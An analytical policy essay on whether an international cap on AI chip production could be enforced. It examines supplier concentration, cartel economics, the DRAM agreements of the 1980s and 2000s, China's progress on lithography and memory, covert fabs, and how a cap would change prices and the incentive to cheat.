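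Nobody publishes reliable market shares for advanced packaging, though TSMC clearly leads. *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, describes orders spilling over from TSMC to SPIL, Amkor and Intel because TSMC can't keep up. *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？* (蘇, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects a version of TSMC's CoWoS to remain the main packaging process for AI chips until 2028.

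Chip design is becoming less concentrated. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70 percent and cites a forecast that servers with custom chips, such as Google's, will make up 27.8 percent of AI server shipments in 2026. A cap on designers would have to bind Nvidia, AMD and at least five other large American companies, while a cap on packaging would reach nearly all of them through TSMC.

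The companies are few, but more governments have a hold over them.

| Step | Main companies | Home governments | Other governments with a hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | United States (light sources), Germany (optics) |
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC; also Samsung, Intel and, further behind, SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China | Netherlands (machines), Japan (chemicals and equipment) |
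| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | China (hosts other memory factories of both Korean companies) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC; also SPIL, Amkor and Intel | Taiwan, United States | South Korea (hosts Amkor factories) |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon; Huawei in China | United States, China | Taiwan (makes most of the chips) |

### Why small numbers should help

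Economists usually explain the advantage of small numbers with a repeated game, in which the same companies choose their output again and again. Suppose three identical companies sell the same chip, and the margin on each chip, in dollars, is 120 minus the industry's yearly output in thousands. Their joint profit peaks at $3.6 million, when they make 60,000 chips between them at a margin of $60. Each company then makes 20,000 chips and earns $1.2 million.

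A company that cheats does best by doubling its output to 40,000 chips. The margin drops to $40, but the cheat earns $1.6 million that year. The other two then retaliate by returning to ordinary competition, in which each company sets its own output. All three make 30,000 chips and earn $900,000 a year. Cheating gains the company $400,000 once and costs it $300,000 in every later year.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on the company's discount factor, δ, the value today of a dollar of profit one period from now. The later losses are worth $300,000 × δ/(1 − δ) today. They equal or exceed the gain if δ is at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

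The same reasoning works for any number of equal companies, n. To keep the algebra short, let the margin be 1 minus total output. Each company then earns:

- 1/(4n) under restraint, because joint profit is highest when total output is 1/2
- (n + 1)²/(16n²) in the period when it cheats, because its best output is (n + 1)/(4n) and the margin comes to the same amount
- 1/(n + 1)² under ordinary competition, where output and margin are both 1/(n + 1)

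Call these three profits R, D and C. Permanent restraint is worth R/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth D + δC/(1 − δ). Restraint is worth at least as much if

δ ≥ (D − R)/(D − C) = (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1).

The patience threshold is 0.57 for three companies, 0.67 for six and 0.78 for twelve. Each company has to be more patient as the number of companies grows, because it has a smaller share to lose and more of the market to take from the others.

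The number of members matters less than these thresholds suggest. A company that discounts the future by 10 percent a year values next year's dollar at 91 cents, which is above all of them. Three such companies could keep to their agreement even if cheating went unnoticed for nearly six years, and twelve could do so if it went unnoticed for about two and a half. Outsiders estimate OPEC members' production every month, so under the model OPEC's quotas should hold. They probably failed because OPEC members rarely retaliate against cheating, while the model assumes they always do. Colgan saw no evidence that even Saudi Arabia was ready to discipline the others.

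### What the model leaves out

In the model, if one of twelve companies cheated, it would increase its output from 5,000 chips to 32,500. No oil state or chip maker has that much idle capacity. Suppose a company's factories are only big enough for the output it would choose under ordinary competition. If one of three companies cheated, it would then make 30,000 chips and earn $1.5 million. It would gain $300,000 once and lose $300,000 a year afterwards, so the threshold falls to 0.5. The threshold is also exactly 0.5 for twelve companies, or any other number. The advantage of having fewer companies in this model therefore depends entirely on a cheat being able to produce more than its competitive output.

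The room to cheat by diverting capacity varies a lot between production steps. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced wafers in 2025, so a company that wanted to cheat at that step could switch wafers from phones to accelerators. The same four designers used more than 90 percent of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging, which left little to divert. Epoch's newer estimate of their CoWoS share, after TSMC expanded, is 80 to 85 percent, which leaves slightly more. Memory makers can also convert lines between ordinary memory and HBM. SK Hynix moved some capacity out of HBM in 2026 when its newest product ran late. Packaging is therefore the step where a cheat would find it hardest to expand quickly.

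The model also assumes that the companies choose the limit themselves, at the level that earns them the most. A safety cap could be much tighter. In the three-company example, ordinary competition produces 90,000 chips a year. If a treaty cut that to 30,000, each company would make 10,000 chips at a margin of $90 and earn $900,000, the same as it earns without an agreement. The threat of going back to competition would then not deter any company from cheating, and the cap would depend entirely on inspectors and penalties.

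Finally, chip makers differ greatly in size. The OECD thinks the risk of collusion is fairly low at the leading edge, partly because one company dominates many of the steps and can earn monopoly profits legally. TSMC has little to gain from a cartel with much smaller rivals. Its dominance also makes it far more important to a cap than the other chip makers.

### When governments managed memory chips

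Governments have run one scheme in the market for ordinary computer memory, or DRAM, and companies have run another. In the mid-1980s Japanese companies such as NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi made most of the world's supply. Prices collapsed in 1985, and most American makers, including Intel, stopped making DRAM. The American industry accused the Japanese companies of dumping, or selling abroad below cost or below the price at home.

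The US and Japan signed the Semiconductor Agreement in September 1986. The US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company from that company's costs. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, agreed to monitor prices in other countries too, so that buyers couldn't avoid the minimum by buying elsewhere. Japan also promised to help foreign chip makers sell more in Japan.

In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods, partly because cheap chips kept turning up in other countries. MITI meanwhile pressed the companies to make fewer chips, and they cut production. It relied mostly on administrative guidance, the Japanese officials' term for requests that a company refuses at its own risk. It also used its control over export licences.

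DRAM normally gets cheaper every year, but in 1988 its price rose, and American computer makers struggled to get enough. The agreement was one cause of the shortage. Demand for computers was also booming, and the industry was having trouble moving to a new generation of chips. The production cuts had come just before the boom and made the shortage worse.

Most of the scarcity rent went to the Japanese companies because they sold most of the chips, so the American government had helped to enrich the companies it had accused of dumping. Micron and Texas Instruments, which had stayed in the business, did well too, while computer makers and their customers paid higher prices. The European Community also objected, and in 1988 a panel under the world trade rules of the time found that MITI's controls unlawfully restricted exports.

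South Korean companies benefited without limiting their own sales. Samsung had entered the DRAM business only in 1983 and had lost a lot of money in the slump. The agreement did not apply to it, so it could sell as many chips as it could make at the higher price, and it kept building factories. By 1992 it was the world's largest DRAM maker. Samsung's willingness to invest through losses probably mattered more than the agreement, but the agreement made that strategy profitable sooner.

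This is the closest precedent for a cap on chips, and it is encouraging in one respect. Within about a year, two governments got a small group of private chip makers to produce less than they wanted to. But the governments couldn't stop a company in a third country from expanding, just as the Tin Council couldn't stop Brazil. An outside company would take longer to do the same now, because entering leading-edge fabrication costs much more than entering the DRAM business did in 1983.

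### When memory makers managed themselves

The OECD lists ten members of the price-fixing cartel of 1998 to 2002: Samsung, Hynix, Infineon, Elpida, Micron, NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba, Mitsubishi and Nanya. The model suggests that a cartel of that size would be hard to sustain, since the threshold for ten equal companies is 0.75, not far below the figure for twelve. The companies still coordinated the prices they charged computer makers for about four years, a little less than the average for cartels between companies.

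The DRAM cartel had limited control over the market. DRAM revenue fell by more than half in 2001, when demand for computers slumped. The cartel may have made prices higher than they would otherwise have been, but it didn't keep them steady. It also never had to divide up output, as a cap would.

The authorities ended the cartel. The US Justice Department began investigating in 2002, and over the next few years Samsung paid fines of $300 million, Hynix $185 million and Infineon $160 million. Some Samsung executives went to prison. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine companies a total of €331 million and spared Micron, which had reported the cartel. A lawful cap would not face prosecution, and the case suggests that ten chip makers can cooperate for several years when it is profitable.

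Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, had 87 percent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. Total revenue rose by 24.5 percent that quarter, as orders from American cloud companies drove up prices. The memory makers already earn large profits from scarcity without any agreement, and they can still expand. A cap would also give them high prices, but it would stop them from expanding.

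### Can one refusal defeat a cap?

With few producers, each is harder to do without. If one of twelve equal oil producers refuses to join, the others still control 92 percent of the group's output, whereas if TSMC refuses, the other makers of leading-edge wafers control about 10 percent of output.

Chips have a safeguard that oil lacks. Each accelerator passes through several companies, so one company's refusal defeats the cap only if nobody at another step is willing and able to enforce it. Suppose the cap is six million accelerators a year, and Samsung breaks it by making extra memory. The extra memory is no use for accelerators if TSMC packages only six million. If TSMC breaks the cap instead, the three memory makers could enforce it by supplying only enough memory for six million, provided all three agreed. ASML could also stop selling TSMC new machines, although the ones TSMC already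 has would keep working.

The companies would care which production step was used to enforce the cap. If packaging were the limit, TSMC could charge more for it, while the memory makers would sell less and have less bargaining power. If memory were the limit, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would collect most of the scarcity rent. Taiwan and South Korea would probably each want the cap to apply to their own companies' step, because those companies would profit from the scarcity.

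A company that refused the cap would also have plenty of help from customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three makers of high-bandwidth memory as effectively sold out, with the shortage likely to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines.

Another objection is that oil states own their oil, while chip makers are private. The Saudi government owns nearly all of Saudi Aramco and can order it to pump less. Taiwan's government holds only a small stake in TSMC, so it would need a law or a licensing system to limit the company's output, and shareholders could challenge those limits in court.

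But private ownership can make a quota easier to enforce. From the 1930s to the early 1970s the Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency, limited how much oil private companies could pump. When producers in East Texas ignored the limits in 1931, the governor sent in the National Guard to shut the wells. Some producers kept smuggling oil out of the state until Congress banned the trade in 1935. No one could enforce a quota on Kuwait or Venezuela this way. A company under one determined government is probably easier to bind than a sovereign state, because the government can fine it, withdraw its licence or prosecute its managers.

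### Six governments, or two?

Binding the big chip makers is complicated because they answer to more than one government. Samsung and SK Hynix are based in South Korea, run large memory factories in China and need American permission to send certain equipment to those factories. TSMC makes advanced chips in Taiwan and Arizona.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that fabs, packaging plants and suppliers are few enough for governments to halt chip production altogether if they had to. They consider only technical feasibility and explicitly leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which determine how many parties a cap really has. Judging by the table above, at least six governments could seriously damage a cap: the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

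The United States can put pressure on most other chip-making countries. It claims authority over many foreign-made chips if their makers use American technology. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, worth about $1.4 billion. New American export controls then effectively closed that market to the South Korean company, without a treaty.

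That demand was easier to meet than a cap would be, though. American chip designers were soon buying nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, so the memory makers found new buyers to replace the customers they lost. Under a cap, they would have to leave orders unfilled.

Taiwan has been uneasy about even the easier kind of limit. In June 2026 it was considering curbs on AI chip sales to China, to align its rules with American ones. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) noted that unauthorised exports of this kind were not a crime there. Taiwan's leaders had already said they were uncomfortable restricting an industry that had given Taiwan the world's fifth-largest stock market.

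Taiwan would also have trouble signing a treaty. China claims the island, and most countries don't recognise it as a state. A cap led jointly by the United States and China would need a way to bind TSMC that Beijing and Taipei could both accept. Taiwan's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory" is a precedent, but it took more than a decade to negotiate.

If American pressure were enough to bring in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, the negotiation would be between the United States and China. The formula gives a threshold of only 0.53 for two parties, but it assumes they care about profits from selling chips, and these two governments care at least as much about who has more computing power. China's chip makers are still well behind TSMC, so the other five countries could bind most of the world's production without China. They would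 be unlikely to try, because an American government that limited its own supply while China expanded could face the same objection President Trump made to a slowdown in September.

China would face an extreme form of the baseline problem. In 2025 Nvidia still had an estimated 54 percent of the Chinese market for accelerators and Huawei had 28 percent, according to the OECD. A quota based on past production would hold Chinese companies to a small share of world output just as they were trying to replace foreign chips with their own. Chinese negotiators would presumably ask for a share based on planned capacity or the size of the economy. Under a fixed total, any increase for China would have to come out of the quotas of companies in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States.

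## How soon could a new producer appear outside the cap?

The tin and coffee agreements broke down partly because producers who had never signed them increased output. How quickly outsiders can do this depends on the commodity and how it is produced. An American shale company can usually have a new well producing within a year of deciding to drill, for around $10 million. A coffee farmer waits three or four years for a young tree's first real crop. ExxonMobil found the Liza oil field off Guyana in 2015, spent about $4 billion, and began pumping at the end of 2019, which was fast for an offshore field. A mechanised tin mine can easily take ten years from exploration to first production, though Brazil's wildcat miners could start with little more than shovels.

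A country that had to build its own EUV machines would probably need at least a decade to become a new producer. If ASML will sell it machines, a newcomer may be able to catch up in about five years. An established company can add a fab in less than five years, and China already makes weaker accelerators with older equipment.

### An established company adds a fab

TSMC announced its first advanced fab in Arizona in May 2020, budgeting $12 billion and planning to start production in 2024. Construction began in 2021. In 2023 the company postponed the opening to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, but the fab reached volume production at the end of 2024. TSMC usually needs two or three years to build a fab in Taiwan. By 2025, its plans for Arizona had grown to six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre for a total of $165 billion, so a single leading-edge fab probably costs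 more than $20 billion.

A newcomer is unlikely to be faster than TSMC was in Arizona. TSMC was copying a process it already ran in Taiwan, had customers waiting, and flew in experienced engineers. Even then, the Arizona site couldn't finish an accelerator, so the first Nvidia processors it made, in 2025, had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging.

Any serious cap would include TSMC, so its new fabs would not be outside supply. But if a fab were half built when the cap began, TSMC would open a $20 billion factory a year or two later with no quota for its output. It would then have the same complaint that the United Arab Emirates had about its idle wells.

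### A newcomer buys the machines

Chip makers name each generation of their technology in nanometres, such as 7 nm or 2 nm. The number no longer measures any part of the chip, but newer processes have smaller numbers and fit more transistors into the same area.

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, set up Rapidus in 2022 to make 2 nm chips. At the time, Japan's own companies made nothing more advanced than 40 nm processors. Rapidus licensed the technology from IBM and sent engineers to learn it in Albany, New York. It began building its factory in Hokkaido in September 2023, received its first EUV machine in December 2024 and had working test transistors by July 2025. It aims to start mass production in 2027 and expects to need about ¥5 trillion, or a little over $30 billion, to do so. The Japanese government has provided most of the money so far.

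If Rapidus keeps to its schedule, it will reach the leading edge five years after it was founded and only about two years after TSMC began making 2 nm chips. But making thousands of good chips a week is much harder than making a working transistor. GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer, abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018 because finishing it would have cost too much, even though the company had years of experience and a rich owner in Abu Dhabi.

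A cap could close this route. Rapidus can buy EUV machines because the Dutch government allows it. In 2019 the Netherlands, under American pressure, blocked the sale of one to China, and ASML has never sold one there. OPEC has no similar power over its rivals, who can buy drilling rigs from dozens of companies. But the Dutch would have to refuse countries that are now good customers, and a country that feared a refusal might order its machines before the cap began.

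### A country builds its own EUV machines

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Each droplet becomes a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius and gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Almost every material, including air, absorbs this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors that take months to make.

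ASML's *Making EUV* dates the work to 2001, when the company assigned a small team to build a prototype. The first prototypes went to research centres in Belgium and New York in 2006. The New York one made test chips in 2008, and ASML shipped a pre-production machine in 2010. Its light source produced one watt, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*, while a commercial fab needs roughly 250. Chip makers began high-volume production with EUV only in 2019. ASML spent more than €6 billion on the research over 17 years, according to its *EUV lithography systems*.

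China also has a prototype EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen finished it in early 2025. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it partly from components of old ASML machines. It fills almost a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The project still had no chips to show in August 2026, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

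In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate EUV light source, which it says uses 90 percent Chinese components. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put its power at 15 watts. That is about a seventeenth of what a fab needs, though well above the power of ASML's 2010 machine if both companies measured at the same point in the light's path. The company promises a commercial product in three to five years. The specialists in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) were doubtful. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University had yet to hear of anyone using in mass production a less advanced lithography machine that China had announced a few years earlier.

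The most careful public forecast is AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which uses ASML's history in two ways. One method measures how long the whole industry took. Commercial EUV development began with an American consortium in 1997, and TSMC was using EUV for 5 nm chips 23 years later, in 2020. At the same pace, China would reach that point in 2038 if its effort began with the "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015, or in 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021.

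The other method is to compare China's machines with ASML's. The Shenzhen prototype looks roughly like the demonstration tools that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. ASML needed 12 to 14 years to get from those tools to 5 nm production, so at the same pace China would reach 5 nm production between 2037 and 2039.

These dates look much later than the Chinese ones, but they refer to different events.

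| Source of the date | Event | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese government's goal, in Reuters | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, in Reuters | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex, in Jo | Commercial EUV light source | 2029–31 |
| AI Futures Project, matching machines | Large-scale 5 nm production with Chinese EUV machines | 2037–39 |
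| AI Futures Project, timing the industry | Large-scale 5 nm production with Chinese EUV machines | 2038–44 |

ASML took 11 years to get from its first test chips to high-volume production. If the Shenzhen machine made its first working chips in 2030 and China then took as long as ASML, it would reach high-volume production in 2041, so the insiders and the forecasters could both be right.

China might well be quicker than ASML, because ASML had to find out whether EUV would work at all. It tried xenon before settling on tin, for example, and nobody needs to repeat that. China can also hire ASML's former employees, steal its secrets and take apart older machines. AI may help with software and simulation, although much of the work still consists of physical experiments, and the AI Futures Project treats the size of this effect as one of its largest uncertainties. (A cap that slowed AI down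 would presumably also reduce this help.)

Other differences make a later date more likely. ASML could rely on Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers, both already among the best in the world, while Chinese suppliers have far less experience. A new machine also needs a chip maker willing to run real wafers through it and report what goes wrong. TSMC, Intel and Samsung did this for ASML and also invested in it. Chinese fabs have mostly avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could get ASML's.

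The only evidence is one company's history, so nobody can say how likely an early success is. A decade seems a reasonable central estimate for developing domestic EUV, and a cap meant to last 20 years should not depend on it taking longer.

### A country makes weaker chips with older machines

China can make AI accelerators without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Its leading chip maker, SMIC, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. The most precise DUV machines, called immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. They still can't print the finest lines in one pass, so SMIC uses several overlapping passes. Each extra pass takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last one. TSMC used the same method for its first 7 nm chips in 2018.

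These DUV machines are also mostly ASML's. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7 nm chips to DUV machines stockpiled before export restrictions took effect. China imported about 180 DUV machines of various kinds between 2021 and 2024, by the AI Futures Project's count. A cap's enforcers could not take these machines back, but they could try to cut off spare parts and repairs.

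SMIC has since moved one step beyond 7 nm. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reported that its newest process, N+3, makes a good phone processor for Huawei, but that too few large AI chips would work. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, and one in the wrong place can ruin a chip. In the simplest model, the share of good chips (the yield) is

yield = e^(−D × A),

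where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Suppose D is 0.5. A phone processor of 1 square centimetre then has a yield of 61 percent, while a processor of 8 square centimetres, about the size of an H100's, has a yield of 2 percent. If SMIC cut the defects to 0.1 per square centimetre, the yields would be 90 and 45 percent. Designers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts, so real yields for large chips are better than the formula suggests, but the penalty for size remains. This is why a new phone chip from SMIC is poor evidence that it can make accelerators on the same process.

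To expand without ASML, China needs its own DUV machines. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports a plan to build about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. James compares the five with ASML's 130 a year. TrendForce cites analysts at the bank UBS, who expect high-volume production of such machines in two to five years and don't expect Chinese EUV machines within a decade. The AI Futures Project's date for DUV is later, the mid-2030s, because it is for a harder milestone, large-scale production of 7 nm chips on Chinese machines. A first machine might manage only 28 nm. That isn't good enough for a competitive accelerator, but the machine could take over simpler layers and free ASML's machines for the difficult ones.

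### Memory is the tighter limit for now

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), not SMIC's wafer output, currently limits production of Chinese accelerators. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could have up to 1.5 million AI processor dies (the separate pieces cut from a wafer) in 2025, but only enough HBM to finish 200,000 to 300,000 accelerators. Huawei's main model uses two dies, so well over half of the dies would go unused.

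Chinese companies have paid several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels since the American export controls of December 2024, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its Ascend 950DT accelerator, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier (China Economic Review, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits*, 2026).

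CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to fill the gap. At the end of October it expected to begin limited production of HBM3E, the memory used in Nvidia's H200, within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's chips were usable, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and in tests CXMT's chips performed more like the previous generation. At a yield of 25 percent, CXMT would have to start 2.8 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of good ones. That is expensive, but it won't necessarily stop CXMT, because its customers are paying smugglers' prices.

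No Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume by late November, yet Huawei was shipping accelerators with own-brand HBM. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found no named supplier for it. A cap that counted memory would have trouble with a producer whose memory supplier was unknown.

### How much computing power does Huawei add?

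*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, is the clearest attempt to compare China's output with Nvidia's. McGuire multiplied the number of chips that Huawei and Nvidia might make each year by the rated processing power of each model. The analysis dates from December 2025, just after the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China, and argues against that decision.

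McGuire used two scenarios for Huawei because nobody outside the company knows how many chips it makes. Even the lower scenario matched the highest public estimate for 2025, and the higher one was twice that. McGuire took Nvidia's 2025 figure from its chief executive and assumed growth of 50 percent a year, slower than its earlier growth.

| Year | Huawei, lower scenario | Huawei, higher scenario | Nvidia | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, higher scenario |
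| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

In the higher scenario, Huawei makes 40 percent as many chips as Nvidia in 2027, but they provide only 2 percent as much computing power because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. Huawei's published plans at the time showed its 2026 models with less processing power than the one it was already selling. McGuire suspected that SMIC was struggling to make the more powerful chip in quantity.

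McGuire assumed that Huawei would make only the 950 series in 2027. But in September 2026 Huawei said its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Huawei's earlier plans rated the 960 at about twice the speed of the 950, so if every chip it made in 2027 were a 960, the share would rise from 2 percent to about 4 percent. The memory shortage could lower the share, since it makes 4 million chips of any kind look unlikely. McGuire's broad conclusion still seems right, although it leaves out Cambricon and other Chinese designers as well as Nvidia's American rivals.

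Huawei's share falls in McGuire's figures because Nvidia keeps growing, which a cap would prevent. If a cap held Nvidia to the computing power it produced in 2026, while Huawei stayed outside the cap and met the higher scenario, Huawei's share in 2027 would be nearly 8 percent instead of 2 percent.

If Huawei's output kept doubling every year, it would overtake Nvidia's capped output in 2031, though that pace is probably too fast for a company short of memory and lithography machines. If it grew by a fixed amount each year instead, Huawei would by then still be making about 24 percent as much computing power outside the cap as Nvidia was allowed to make under it. For comparison, Brazil was producing about a quarter of the world's tin a few years after the Tin Council collapsed.

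The most likely problem is that China stays outside the cap, because it already has chipmakers and the cap itself would help them catch up. The claim that entry takes a decade doesn't account for this. If China joined, those companies would be inside the cap, and the next candidate would be much further behind.

An outsider can also get chips from the companies that the cap is supposed to bind. According to McGuire, TSMC, the leading producer, illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei's accelerators in 2023 and 2024. If that is right, much of Huawei's early output came from TSMC despite export controls, without China having to build the fabs itself.

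### Would a cap pay for its own competitors?

A chip cap could raise prices enough to fund new producers, much as high tin and coffee prices did. If the cap raised the price of an accelerator by $10,000, a company outside it that sold a million a year would earn an extra $10 billion each year, more than ASML spent on EUV research in 17 years.

Fear of being cut off from chips could be a stronger motive than profit, because it gives a government reason to build fabs even if they lose money. China's response to export controls is the best available evidence, because the controls created a shortage in one country much as a cap would worldwide. The third phase of China's main semiconductor fund has $48 billion to invest, and its stated targets include lithography. Goldman Sachs expects spending on fab equipment in China to rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028, according to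 TrendForce. YMTC, which makes storage chips, bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022, and is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools.

But the same evidence shows that spending can replace some kinds of equipment much faster than others. Seven years after the Netherlands blocked the first EUV sale, China had replaced a lot of equipment for etching and coating wafers but still had no EUV machine that could make a chip. Accelerators are already so profitable, and governments so anxious about supply, that a cap might not make anyone work much faster on the hardest problems. It would more likely encourage companies such as CXMT to expand with equipment they can already get, and persuade investors that high prices would last long enough to repay them.

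The members could reduce the fear by continuing to sell chips to countries outside the cap. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, which should weaken the case for buying Huawei's chips. But the Chinese government doesn't seem to want to rely on such sales. It refused imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia model, though McGuire thinks this was probably a bargaining tactic. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect China to switch almost completely to Chinese chips. Selling chips to outside countries would also defeat much of the purpose of a cap if those countries used them for the AI development that the members feared.

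Some critics go further and argue that controlling chip production is pointless whether extremely powerful AI arrives soon or late. If it arrives within two or three years, they say, a fab that starts construction now will open too late to matter. If it takes decades, they argue, China will have caught up, and in the meantime sellers will get chips to whoever can make the most money from them, just as Russia still sells oil despite sanctions.

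The gap between the two cases weakens this argument. Powerful AI might arrive in five or ten years, which is long enough for limits on equipment to reduce the supply of chips but too short for China to develop commercial EUV. SMIC was visibly short of EUV within about four years of the 2019 ban. Limits on chips themselves work faster, probably within a year or two, because a developer only needs time to install the chips and train a model.

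Chips are also harder to redirect than oil. Buyers can test crude oil, but they can't easily prove that a chip has no hidden backdoor, so companies care who made it. Renting chips in another country is an imperfect substitute for owning them, because the provider's government can cut off access. These are good reasons to take export controls seriously, though a critic could accept them and still doubt that it matters much where new fabs are built.

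The argument that new producers would soon undermine a cartel is even weaker against a chip cap. Building a fab takes years, but an existing one can cut production in weeks or months, so a cap would reduce the number of new chips long before any new fab could replace them. The argument is stronger over the long term, because a cap that didn't include China might limit supply substantially for five years but much less after ten.

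### Could someone build a secret fab?

All of these estimates assume that a new producer would be visible. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to hold for the next few years, because a fab able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly. They give no calculation or source for this.

A commercial fab would probably be hard to hide. A leading-edge site employs thousands of people and can use more than 100 megawatts of electricity. One of ASML's most advanced machines is the size of a school bus and weighs 180 tonnes, and ASML knows who bought every EUV machine it has made. A secret fab large enough to undermine a cap of millions of accelerators would need many of these machines, as well as a hidden supply of memory.

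The Shenzhen project is a partial counterexample, because a government evidently can hide a large piece of semiconductor research from the public. Its workers kept a machine that fills a factory floor out of the news for most of a year, even though thousands of engineers worked on the wider effort. However, the machine had made no chips, and foreign intelligence agencies may have known about it all along.

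A secret fab wouldn't have to be commercial, either. Research centres such as imec in Belgium make small batches of advanced test chips in buildings much smaller than a TSMC fab. Suppose a government equipped a line of that size with older DUV machines and ran 100 wafers of 7 nm AI processors through it. At 60 processors per wafer and a 30 percent yield, it would get 1,800 good dies, enough for 900 two-die accelerators like Huawei's Ascend 910C. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, so the batch would perform about as well as 540 H100s.

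That is a tiny amount compared with a cap of six million accelerators. But 16 H100s could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about two years. The secret batch could reach it in about three weeks, if its owner could obtain the memory and run the chips together efficiently.

Koopmanschap and Barten's claim therefore holds, because none of these would be frontier chips, but a violation might not need them. They accept that covert fabs become feasible as the computing power needed for a violation falls, and suggest tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips. They expect hidden data centres to become a problem sooner than covert fabs, because a few hundred accelerators fit into a much smaller building than the fab that made them. A government that wanted secret computing power equivalent to 540 H100s would find it far easier to hide chips it already owned than to build a fab.

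## Does a safety motive remove the reason to cheat?

A shared fear of AI might stop governments from cheating on a cap, but chip companies would still profit from cheating. Any limit that keeps output below what buyers want raises the price, whatever its purpose.

### How a cap changes prices and profits

Suppose the price of a chip, in dollars, is 100 minus the number sold, and each chip costs $20 to make. Three equal companies, each choosing its own output, would sell 60 chips in total.

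| Chips sold | Price | Margin per chip | Producers' total profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 (no cap) | $40 | $20 | $1,200 |
| 40 | $60 | $40 | $1,600 |
| 20 | $80 | $60 | $1,200 |

Under a cap of 40, the producers sell a third fewer chips but earn a third more. Under a cap of 20, they earn the same as they would with no cap, and only a cap below 20 would cost them money as a group.

The gain from selling one extra chip, however, rises as the cap tightens. A smuggler or a small outside producer would make about $20 on it with no cap, $40 under a cap of 40 chips and $60 under a cap of 20. A member with a third of the market would make less, because the extra chip would also lower the price of each of its other chips by a dollar. It would gain nothing with no cap, about $26 under the cap of 40 and about $52 under the cap of 20. A cartel would choose the cap of 40 because that maximizes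 its profit, so members would be more tempted to cheat under a tighter safety cap than under a cartel's cap.

Prices can rise much more than in the example, where a cut of a third raises the price by only half. Since 2015 the European Union has limited the supply of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate. As the EU approached a 37 percent cut in 2018, prices peaked at 6 to 13 times their 2015 level, according to *Illegal trade in refrigerants* by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime. Owners of refrigeration equipment can't easily switch to another gas, so they keep buying HFCs when the price rises. AI companies might be just as reluctant to go without chips.

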